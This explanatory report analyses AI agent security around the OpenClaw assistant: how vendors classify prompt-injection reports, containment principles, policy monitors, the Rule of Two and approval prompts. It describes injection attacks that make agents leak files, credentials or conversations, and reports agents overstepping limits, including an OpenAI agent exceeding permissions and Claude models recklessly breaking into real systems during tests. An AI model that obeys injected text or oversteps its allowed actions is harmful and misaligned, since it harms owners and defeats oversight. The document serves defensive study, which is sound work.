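*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks to established software weaknesses. Excessive agency, for example, corresponds to programs that carry out an action without checking who is asking or whether they are allowed to. Only misinformation has no equivalent. However, the fix for an established weakness may not work for its counterpart in agents. The paper matches prompt injection to several weaknesses, including SQL injection, which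 has a complete fix that does not carry over to prompt injection.

Permissions are the only case where the result of the removal test depends on what uses them. If an email makes the agent delete its owner's files, the harm requires injection. Someone with a stolen gateway token can use the same permission without injection, and the permission can also lead to damage when nobody is attacking.

### Harm with no attacker

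*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects complaints and warnings about OpenClaw from Reddit and the project's public issue list. One user had connected the assistant to Discord and Telegram and wrote that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another reported that the assistant got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Nobody has verified either story, but both are believable and could have happened without an attacker.

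Accidental disclosure can be harder to notice. Akhond and colleagues reconstructed one example with dummy passwords. A user asks the agent to find out why a project on their computer doesn't work. The agent reasonably checks the settings files, then includes some of the passwords and keys it finds there in its answer. If only the owner reads the answer, the harm may be limited to a secret being left in the chat history, but in a group chat every member can see it. The example shows how such a leak would work and was not meant to measure how common it is.

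Sometimes the owner causes the harm by configuring the assistant incorrectly. Huang describes a setting that, if chosen badly, puts several authorized users of the same assistant into one shared conversation. The assistant might then tell one of them what another wrote in confidence, without any of them having done anything wrong.

None of these cases involves hostile text that could be removed. Even a model immune to prompt injection would still send the messages, repeat the task and print the passwords if it misjudged what its owner wanted.

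An agent can also understand its task well but go too far to finish it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent exceeded its permitted limits while pursuing a task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

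A test that tells a model to break into computers shows what a capable model can do when its task, rather than an attacker, leads it to overstep. It is a poor guide to how often an assistant that files invoices will do so. Owners who rely on obstacles alone to restrain a model face more risk as models get better at getting around them.

SecurityScorecard, by contrast, argues that the immediate risk with OpenClaw is access and exposed infrastructure, not autonomy. Its scans support the claim about exposed infrastructure, but they can hardly show that autonomy is not an immediate risk, because an external scan can find an open control panel but not an assistant that has deleted the wrong folder.

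### Counting reports instead of losses

No shared record of incidents shows how much harm comes from each route. For OpenClaw, the closest substitute is a study by Akhond and colleagues. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues that the project had labelled as security-related. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidate posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of them, along with 180 of the issues. The reviewers then labelled every weakness they could find evidence for, 521 in total.

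Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the labels. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, and unsafe code, including malicious skills, for 11.7%. The injection category includes conventional failures to check input as well as prompt injection. Those failures were common in the project's issues, so prompt injection's share must be lower than 16.7%.

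That is probably good evidence that OpenClaw's users and developers worry about many problems besides prompt injection, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Akhond and colleagues state that a label does not mean they confirmed an exploitable flaw. Reddit posts received two labels on average and issues only slightly more than one, so a long list of worries counted for more than a precise report of one bug. The prompt injection warning that gave the paper its title describes what a malicious email "could" do. Another post repeats a figure of more than 900 exposed gateways.

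In the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, only 2.3% of OpenClaw's flaws were in the text the model reads, while injection accounts for 16.7% in this study. Both figures describe the same platform in the same year, but they differ because researchers file advisories about specific code, while Reddit users write about whatever frightens or annoys them. Someone who lost money through a stolen key and someone who had only read about stolen keys could each count once in the Reddit total.

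## What platforms count as a vulnerability

Counts of security flaws also depend on which reports a platform's developers accept. Suppose a stranger's email gets the home assistant to send the owner's tax return to an outside address. The assistant has permission to read the owner's files and to send mail, so no password, sandbox or permission check has failed. The platform's developers could call this a security flaw, which they would then have to fix. They could call it a weakness of the model and leave the fix to the company that trained it. Or they could call it a known limit of the product, and the owner would have to accept the risk or change the settings.

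Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a "security vulnerability", which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Abuse risks are often inherent in the feature, so Google prefers to add protections and keep the feature running. An assistant's ability to send mail fits the description of an abuse risk well. Two people can therefore agree on what happened to the tax return and still disagree about whether the platform has a vulnerability.

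### How OpenClaw's rule changed

OpenClaw keeps its reporting rules in its public code repository. The developers added a list of out-of-scope reports on 30 January 2026. As of 8 February, the list in OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) excluded public internet exposure, uses that the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, the last item ruled out even an injection that broke out of a sandbox.

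OpenClaw kept this wording in release 2026.2.22. On 24 February, it still excluded all prompt injection, but a new list of common false positives included only injections "without a boundary bypass". Two days later, the documentation from OpenClaw (2026) had the narrower rule. OpenClaw later added the rule to its policy, which now excludes "Prompt-injection-only attacks (without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass)".

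Under this test, an injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a boundary outside the model that should have stopped it. The boundaries listed in the policy are trust in the host computer and its configuration, authentication, rules on tools, sandboxing, and command approvals.

The change was probably smaller in practice than on paper. While the blanket exclusion was still in force, the developers fixed a flaw that let a stranger write text into the platform's logs. GitLab Advisory Database describes the harm as indirect prompt injection, which could occur if a model later read those logs. The developers presumably accepted the report because the gateway should have cleaned the text before logging it, whatever a model might do with it. The current policy's list of false positives also still includes the unqualified remark that prompt injection is out of scope.

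OpenClaw's other exclusions have little to do with injection. They cover control panels that owners expose to the internet, reports that require write access to the assistant's memory files, and malicious plugins that an owner has installed. So the policy also excludes several of the dangers that people cite when arguing against a focus on injection.

### "Nothing is out of scope"

Since 8 February, the policy has sent readers to a separate trust page for reporting instructions. On that page, OpenClaw writes that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists prompt injection first among the risks of agents, followed by indirect injection.

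The two statements are compatible because they have different purposes. "Nothing is out of scope" introduces a list of what the security programme covers, including the gateway, the phone apps, ClawHub, third-party plugins and the maintainers. OpenClaw promises to study and manage the risks to all of these. The policy is narrower and sets out which reports the developers will treat as flaws to repair. In its threat model, OpenClaw rates the remaining risk from direct prompt injection as "Critical", even though the developers would normally close an injection report with no boundary bypass.

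OpenClaw gives low priority to reports that don't propose a remedy, according to its trust page. It says this is meant to filter out automated scanner reports from people who don't understand them. But nobody has a complete remedy for prompt injection. A researcher could suggest tighter default settings instead, though OpenClaw chose some of its loose defaults deliberately.

The descriptions of those defaults also conflict. According to the trust page, OpenClaw denies commands that are not on an approved list and asks the user about them. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of the current documentation, states that commands run on the owner's computer without approval prompts by default, and calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The trust page may describe an older version. A researcher who relied on it would report a command that ran without approval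 as a bypass, and the developers would close the report as normal behaviour.

The assistant's memory is another weak point. OpenClaw treats the assistant's notes as trusted because anyone who can edit them already has access to the owner's computer. But the assistant also writes notes itself, partly from what strangers have sent it, so a stranger's instruction could end up in a trusted file without anyone crossing a security boundary.

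### What other companies accept

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting problems, and this one accepts problems that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. One category is third-party text that hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time, making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and reports about users getting access beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's separate security programme.

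Because OpenAI runs two programmes, it can pay for an injection report without deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability. The 50% threshold saves its staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat, but it also excludes a malicious email that works one time in ten, which a criminal could profitably send to a thousand people.

Microsoft calls prompt injection a vulnerability if it has a specific security impact. It announced its severity ratings for AI flaws in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the current table, Microsoft rates an injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed no click, fits this description. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops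 to "Important". The rating depends on what the attacker gains and how easily, so a vulnerability report doesn't have to show that a permission check failed. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

Microsoft has limited rewards in its Copilot bounty to flaws rated Critical or Important that it did not already know about.

Google started a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. A single panel reviews the reports and pays the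 highest reward available under either the abuse rules or the security rules, so researchers don't earn less if Google classifies a flaw as abuse.

Google has been less generous with Antigravity, its coding agent. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of Antigravity's browser agent as known issues it was working on. Google would not pay for reports of them, in line with its existing rule that known issues in its AI products earn no reward (Google, 2023). It had also flagged one report about Antigravity as intended behaviour, which needs no fix, whereas a company may still fix a known issue.

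Two months later, the security company Pillar Security reported an injection that ran an attacker's code in Antigravity despite Secure Mode, a setting meant to prevent this. According to CyberScoop, Google received the report on 6 January 2026, patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. Google rejected the injections that used actions the agent was already allowed to take and paid for the one that bypassed a restriction. This roughly fits OpenClaw's test, but the known-issues rule could explain the rejections equally well.

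### An injection that uses only allowed tools

The email that makes the assistant send out a tax return does not bypass any restriction. The table shows how each organisation's rules would probably apply to a similar attack on its own product.

| Organisation | Would the report count? |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No, unless the injection got past a restriction outside the model |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the attack works at least half the time |
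| Microsoft | Yes, as Critical if the victim did nothing and Important if the victim had to click |
| Google | Yes, unless Google already lists it as a known issue for that product |

OpenClaw is the exception partly because its developers maintain a platform that runs on other people's computers with other companies' models, so they can't retrain a model that 
followed the instructions in the email. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google offer finished products and can change the platform, the filters and often the model too.

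The model's developer may not accept the report either. OpenAI's programme covers OpenAI's own products, which probably does not include an OpenAI model running inside OpenClaw. The platform's developers could close the report because the model was at fault, and the model's developer could reject it because the product belonged to someone else. The owner would have to deal with the problem by changing the assistant's settings.

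If the owner had restricted outgoing mail to a few named people, either the restriction would have blocked the email containing the tax return, or it would have failed and OpenClaw would have accepted the flaw as a vulnerability.

### An injection that skips an approval

Now suppose the owner requires approval for every command, and a hostile email gets the assistant to run one without asking. This is a vulnerability under OpenClaw's test, because the approval requirement was supposed to work even when the model had been fooled.

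OpenClaw fixed a closely related flaw in April 2026. An agent could use a tool called `gateway` to change some of the platform's settings, and a guard was meant to block changes to sensitive ones. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a list of forbidden settings that the developers updated by hand. The list became incomplete as they added new settings. A misled model could then change the owner's policies, as well as settings that affected how commands ran and where credentials went, and the changes would survive a restart.

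The developers rated the flaw high severity, although only the owner's agent could use the tool. They reasoned that the model is not a trusted party and that the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the owner's settings. They replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, so the guard now blocks any new setting unless somebody allows it. Rapid7 describes a similar gap in versions before 2026.4.20, which left the sandbox rules and other protected settings open to a misled model. To exploit either flaw, an attacker had to mislead the model, by injection or some other means, but the developers could fix both without making the model harder to fool.

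A default installation does not require approval for commands, though, so if the same email made the assistant run the same command, OpenClaw would not count it as a vulnerability. The policy also excludes reports that claim only that a command ran on the owner's computer while the sandbox was off. Owners who turn on approvals are safer, and they can also report failures of those approvals as vulnerabilities.

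### Is the boundary test a good rule?

The best argument for the test is that it produces reports developers can act on. When a guard fails to check a setting, developers can find the mistake, correct it and write an automated test to catch it if it returns. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that an AI feature has no comparable specification. A bad response may come from something the model has always done, and developers may be unable to reproduce or fix it. Ten researchers could also report the same underlying weakness, each demonstrating it with a different email.

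The number of reports makes this worse. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, saw a 540% rise in prompt injection findings in 2025, according to tianpan.co. OpenClaw has no budget to pay for reports, and its maintainers already complain about the volume of AI-generated ones. They can reasonably spend their time on flaws they know how to fix, especially since they tell owners in the documentation to assume that the model can be manipulated.

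The main objection to this test is that the developers decide where the boundaries are. OpenClaw's default settings leave the sandbox off, let commands run without approval and let the assistant send messages across chat services. An injected email could therefore make the assistant delete the owner's files or leak private messages without crossing any boundary in the policy. A platform with no restrictions would have no injection vulnerabilities under this test.

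OpenClaw responds that it makes a personal assistant for one trusted owner, who can add restrictions. That is a good reason to run the owner's commands without checks, but a weaker one for running a command that came from a stranger's email. The stranger isn't trusted, and the platform often can't tell whether the owner or the stranger prompted a command. OpenClaw also advises designing the system so that a manipulated model can do only limited damage, but its default for commands doesn't follow that advice.

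A platform's definition of a vulnerability also affects its advisory statistics. Few of the OpenClaw advisories in the study described earlier concerned the text that the model reads. But for much of the first month the study covered, OpenClaw's policy told people not to report prompt injection, and nobody knows how many reports this discouraged.

Microsoft's test avoids the main objection because a developer can't lower a flaw's severity by removing restrictions, but it requires staff to investigate some attacks they can block only one at a time. OpenClaw could instead copy OpenAI's arrangement, keeping the boundary test for vulnerabilities and opening a second channel for reports of injections that do serious harm under the default settings. A project without a bounty budget may struggle to find people to read those reports.

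## Treating the model itself as untrusted

OpenClaw's test for vulnerabilities assumes that something outside the model should stop a harmful request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper published in May 2026 and since revised, makes this assumption the basis of agent security. Its authors come from Google, Gray Swan AI and three American universities, except for Johann Rehberger, who publishes attacks on AI products on his blog, Embrace The Red. They want designers to treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it. Operating systems already treat programs this way. They limit which files a program can open and don't try to work out whether it is trustworthy.

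If treating the model as untrusted works, ranking the threats matters less. Suppose the home assistant asks to email the owner's tax return to a stranger. The cause might be an injected email, a malicious skill, a poisoned note or the model's own mistake. A rule that mail goes only to named people blocks the request in all four cases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* applies the same reasoning to passwords. A password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

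The position paper covers only outside attackers and leaves misaligned models to AI safety research. But a check on requests works the same way whether or not there is an attacker, and the paper later applies its principles to an incident that didn't involve one.

### Where the check happens

The trusted computing base is the code and data that must keep working correctly even during an attack. For the home assistant, it would include the operating system, the part of the platform that carries out tool calls, and the owner's security settings. The model is outside it, and so are the skills, because strangers wrote them.

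The trusted computing base contains the reference monitor, which checks every request against a policy and approves or rejects it. The natural place for this check is the tool call, because when the model requests a message to the neighbour, nothing has happened yet. The monitor looks up the rule on outgoing messages and allows or refuses the request. It doesn't need to read the email that prompted the request, so the email's wording can't affect how it applies the rule. A second language model would be a poor monitor because a cleverly worded email could influence it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same team, points out that if such a model refused 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker could still search for the other 1%.

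*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also places the decision at the tool call. Besides a valid login, it requires that the right person has authorized the particular action for the task at hand. It calls for every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few documented systems reliably achieve all three.

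The check is harder to place when an agent operates a web browser. The agent requests clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish paying a bill from closing a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages show what a click does.

### Five principles

The position paper takes five principles from older security research. It calls the last one "human weak link".

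| Principle | What it requires | In the home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the permissions its task needs | The invoice skill can open the invoice folder but not the owner's mail |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | The assistant cannot edit the settings that restrict it |
| Complete mediation | Every request goes through the reference monitor | A skill cannot avoid the rule on outgoing mail by opening its own connection |
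| Secure information flow | Sensitive information stays out of places that should not have it | The assistant can read the tax return and write to the neighbour, but cannot put one into the other |
| Allowance for human error | The design takes people's mistakes into account | The platform asks for approval rarely enough that the owner still reads each request |

Least privilege alone would not protect the tax return, because the owner may need the assistant to read tax documents and write to neighbours on the same day. Secure information flow deals with what happens to information after the assistant has legitimately read it.

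Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Adding a sandbox where the agent could work mostly without asking for permission cut the number of prompts by 84%.

### The eleven attacks

As evidence, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products and calls them representative, but it does not explain how they were chosen. In the earlier report, Christodorescu and colleagues presented the same eleven to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities and to show that attackers don't need sophisticated tools. One of the attacks, on the code editor Cursor, comes from Zenity. The other ten come from Rehberger's posts, so the collection mostly reflects what one skilled researcher looked for and found.

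The paper has a table showing which principles each attack broke, but the table does not match the written descriptions for three of the attacks.

| Target | What the attack achieved | Principles marked in the paper's table | Difference in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Leaked private data such as emails | Least privilege, mediation, information flow | None |
| Devin, a coding agent | Opened the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow | None |
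| ChatGPT's memory | Kept sending out the user's conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow | Adds least privilege |
| Amp, a coding agent | Changed the agent's settings to run commands | Tamper resistance, information flow | None |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Took over a user's account | Mediation, information flow | None |
| Command-line tools | Triggered unauthorized actions in the terminal | Mediation, information flow | None |
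| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Copied personal details from a logged-in site | Information flow, human error | Omits human error |
| Devin, second attack | Leaked stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow | None |
| Cursor | Leaked secrets from a developer's files | Least privilege, information flow | Adds mediation and tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | Leaked access keys | Least privilege, information flow | None |
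| Agents that operate a computer | Ran commands supplied by a web page | Least privilege, information flow, human error | None |

According to the paper's table, all eleven attacks broke secure information flow, six broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, two broke tamper resistance and two broke the allowance for human error. The paper's descriptions of the attacks give 11, 7, 4, 3 and 1 for the same principles. In the ChatGPT memory case, the 2025 report named only tamper resistance and information flow in both the table and the description, so the authors probably added least privilege to the description later and forgot to update the table. The discrepancies barely change the order of the principles, but they show that the classification depends on judgement.

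The count of eleven violations of secure information flow is less informative than it looks. The paper defines the principle as keeping sensitive information from leaking, but it counts one of the attacks on Devin as a violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. By that standard, every injection breaks the principle, and all eleven attacks began with injected text.

The ChatGPT memory attack shows how several principles can fail together. Text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. An outsider had altered memory that the app trusted (tamper resistance), the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request required it (least privilege), and private conversations reached a stranger (information flow). OpenAI's fix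 added a check on the addresses ChatGPT connects to, which makes such leaks harder even if malicious instructions get into memory.

All eleven attacks are researchers' demonstrations, and they can't show how common other routes of attack are. The link that stole OpenClaw's login token, for instance, would not have appeared in a collection of injections. No one repeated the eleven attacks with the five principles in place, so the claim that the principles could have prevented them is an expert judgement. For most of the attacks, the paper itself describes a complete defence as difficult or unsolved.

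### Would a robust model be enough?

A developer might prefer to keep improving the model rather than add checks outside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside checks take engineering work, slow agents down and sometimes interfere with legitimate tasks. But it argues that a model deciding what its owner has authorized must interpret ambiguous language, and that an attacker can change the decision by changing the input. The adaptive attacks that beat twelve published defences support the second point. The first point also applies to written policies, because whoever writes them has to interpret the owner's wishes.

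The paper goes too far in suggesting that attackers always succeed with little extra effort. Recent Claude models resist hidden text far better than their predecessors did. But attackers can also mislead a model through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude followed it and sent login credentials to an outside address. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented the theft.

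The reply therefore refutes the claim that a robust model is enough by itself, but it is not an argument against training. The paper allows models to plan and interpret meaning, as long as an independent monitor authorizes the actions that need protection.

### Would a capable model escape?

A sufficiently capable model might find a way around the monitor or out of the sandbox. The position paper responds to this objection with the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which the restrictions blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through a shared service. The paper concludes that the engineers applied the principles incompletely, and that the incident doesn't prove containment ineffective.

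This is true, but after almost any escape, someone can name a principle that the design failed to apply fully. Designers need to know how often competent teams leave such gaps. Anthropic admits to one in Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox worked as its designers intended, but hidden instructions got Claude to send out a user's files through a service that the sandbox had to allow.

Anthropic could repair that gap, which was in a component it had written itself, not in the widely used isolation software around it. The paper's better argument is that removing a permission can never make a previously forbidden action possible, provided the monitor works correctly. Training offers no such assurance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, became worse at resisting pasted instructions. The reply shows that containment can improve steadily, but not that it will improve faster than models learn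 to get around it.

### Turning a request into a policy

A reference monitor needs a policy, and nobody can write a complete one in advance for a general assistant. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but the home assistant's job changes with every message. The roofing request implies that the assistant can read one email, open one firm's website, file one invoice, add one calendar entry and write to one neighbour, but it leaves unclear whether the message to the neighbour can mention the price.

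*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a strict standard, called mutual entailment, for translating such requests into a formal policy. In every situation the agent could reach, the policy must allow exactly the actions that the request allows. No program can check this directly because the request is ambiguous. A model could judge the match, but it may be wrong. The paper leaves three problems open: giving words such as "sensitive" a precise meaning, making the check reliable, and limiting how far a policy can depart from the request.

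Current translators meet weaker standards. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a method for translating written access rules into Rego, a policy language, on 372 rules. It counts a translation as correct if the code compiles and passes a set of tests, which doesn't establish that the code means the same as the original rule. The results suggest that interpreting the rules is harder than writing the code.

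In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate agent instructions into rules written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. A program checks each generated policy for errors and contradictions, and a separate model judges whether it matches the instructions. They tested the method on agents that work with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had coded 23 by hand. On ordinary tasks, the generated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write to a record. Many of these runs may have broken a rule, such as the one requiring confirmation before a change. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not whether agents could still do their work, so the results don't show whether the rules also block legitimate changes.

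In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both security and usefulness. In their system, a model writes a policy after reading only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a stranger's email can't influence the policy. A monitor then enforces the policy, whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. For example, if the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent has to list the transactions first. It can then pay only a sender and an amount on that list.

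Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looked for any permitted series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, depending on the model, and simple lists of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, the attacks mostly misused tools that the task required. Sapien stopped 65% of those 212 attacks, and the lists stopped 32%. These figures exclude the model's own resistance, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates in ordinary injection tests.

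Agents with Sapien were only slightly less useful, completing one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without any policy. Some policies were too literal, such as one that checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the data listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to stop depended on meaning. A policy can require that a message go to the neighbour, but ordinary code can't tell whether the message is truthful. Sapien can use a model to judge that, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool that model too. They call the match between policy and intent an informal "invariant", which the design is meant to preserve but hasn't been proved to.

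Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, doubt that a policy fixed at the start can work for every task. A programmer who asks an agent to find out why a service crashes can't list in advance all the files the agent will need. Xiang and colleagues would let the policy change during the task, with a model judging some of the changes from short, structured descriptions that contain no raw text from outside. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee. They also report that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, so good results there may make fixed policies look more practical than they are. They think the agent may have to ask the user when a request is ambiguous, such as one to summarise "urgent" emails.

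Nobody can yet prove that a generated policy matches an ordinary request, but an owner can get a useful guarantee without translating the whole request into a policy. For example, a rule that mail goes only to five named people is easy to write, and a working monitor will enforce it however the model interprets the task. The rule will block some mail the owner wanted to send, and it won't stop a false message to one of the five.

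### What remains to argue about

People who disagree about the main threat can still agree to enforce rules outside the model, but they then have to decide what to test and fund first. A small team with money for one audit could examine the model, the skill marketplace or the gateway. The eleven attacks are little help in choosing, because all of them began with injection.

In one respect, distrusting the model makes ordinary software flaws more important, because security then depends entirely on the platform. A monitor that checked only the model's tool calls would not have detected the theft of OpenClaw's login token, and the thief could then have changed the settings that the monitor enforces.

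Sapien's remaining attacks are a reason to keep spending money on the model as well. If the policy allows the assistant to write to the neighbour, an injected email could make it give the wrong date for the roofers, and a fixed rule would probably not catch the error. The owner has to rely on the model's judgement, or a second model's, to keep the message accurate.

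## Limiting what a misled agent can do

An assistant's owner decides which accounts it can use, whom it can write to and which commands it can run, usually without writing a formal policy. Containment means choosing these powers so that a misled agent can do only limited damage. An assistant needs some powers to be useful, so the two best-known rules limit which powers it can combine.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

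The home assistant has all three parts of the trifecta in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any one of them were missing, a stranger could not use an email to steal the owner's tax return.

Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. Companies usually fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that for tools that users have combined themselves. A single tool can also contain the whole trifecta. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it read by proposing a change to a project.

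Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code that handles untrusted input. Meta intends the Rule of Two to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
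| What is at stake | Access to private data | [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data |
| How harm happens | A way to communicate externally that could serve to steal the data | [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally |
| What follows | Avoid having all three | Have at most two in a session, or have someone supervise |

An agent "changes state" when it alters something, such as a file, a setting or a booking. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context window, so a new session starts without the earlier text.

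Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the whole inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, which leaves B and C. They could keep it away from real mail and other sensitive data, which leaves A and C. Or they could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft, which leaves A and B. Only the last option would suit the owner of the home assistant, who needs it to read mail from roofers who haven't written before.

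Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) because the trifecta covers data theft but not other harm, such as deleted files. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the ability to change state. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B could therefore write and send freely, but only where nothing important can go wrong, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

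Ayzenberg's reply fixes the logic but makes B very broad. A public social media account holds no private data, but a hostile post could embarrass its owner, so the account presumably counts as sensitive. By that standard, nearly every account an owner would want to connect is sensitive.

Counting by session can also miss untrusted input. A new session with access to the owner's files and outgoing mail may appear to have only B and C, but the assistant's saved notes can contain a stranger's words from an earlier session. The rule works only if the platform treats such notes as untrusted input too. Meta also allows an agent's powers to change in some ways within a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Because the web text would still be in its context window, the agent would also have to lose the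 power to damage those systems.

The Rule of Two's supervision clause may matter most in practice. The roofing request needs all three properties because it involves a stranger's email, the owner's calendar and a message to a neighbour. For an owner who wants that sort of help, the rule is mostly advice to approve actions by hand.

### How people use approval prompts

People are bad at reviewing an agent's actions by hand. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), more than the 93% the company previously reported. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them.

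Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the prompts with its own product. But even if owners were three times as careful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

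The replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to judge each risky action. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages or files the agent has read. Hostile text in those pages and files therefore can't reach it directly, which removes one of the main objections to using a model to check an agent's actions.

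Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts but wants more independent confirmation.

Willison's caution is reasonable. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test didn't include an attacker who adapts to auto mode. Even with no permission checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models, so the test is better evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the second model stops them.

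### Sources, sinks and the Safe Url check

Approval prompts are more useful if they appear rarely and at the moment when something could go wrong. OpenAI looks for these moments using source-sink analysis, a method from older software security. A source is anything an attacker can use to influence the system, such as a web page or an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An owner can use the trifecta to recognize that an assistant is at risk, and source-sink analysis helps an engineer decide where to put a check.

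A link is a sink because a web address can carry data. When a browser loads a page, the site receives the full address and often stores it in a log. If an attacker gets a model to request an address with private information added to it, the attacker can read that information in the log. The request may happen in the background, for example to load an image. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that previewed links automatically and found that injected text triggered unwanted outside requests about 89% of the time. Safety checks on the agent's visible reply failed to detect 95% of the successful attacks.

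OpenAI's defence for ChatGPT is called Safe Url. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent is about to load a web address, perhaps for an article or an image.
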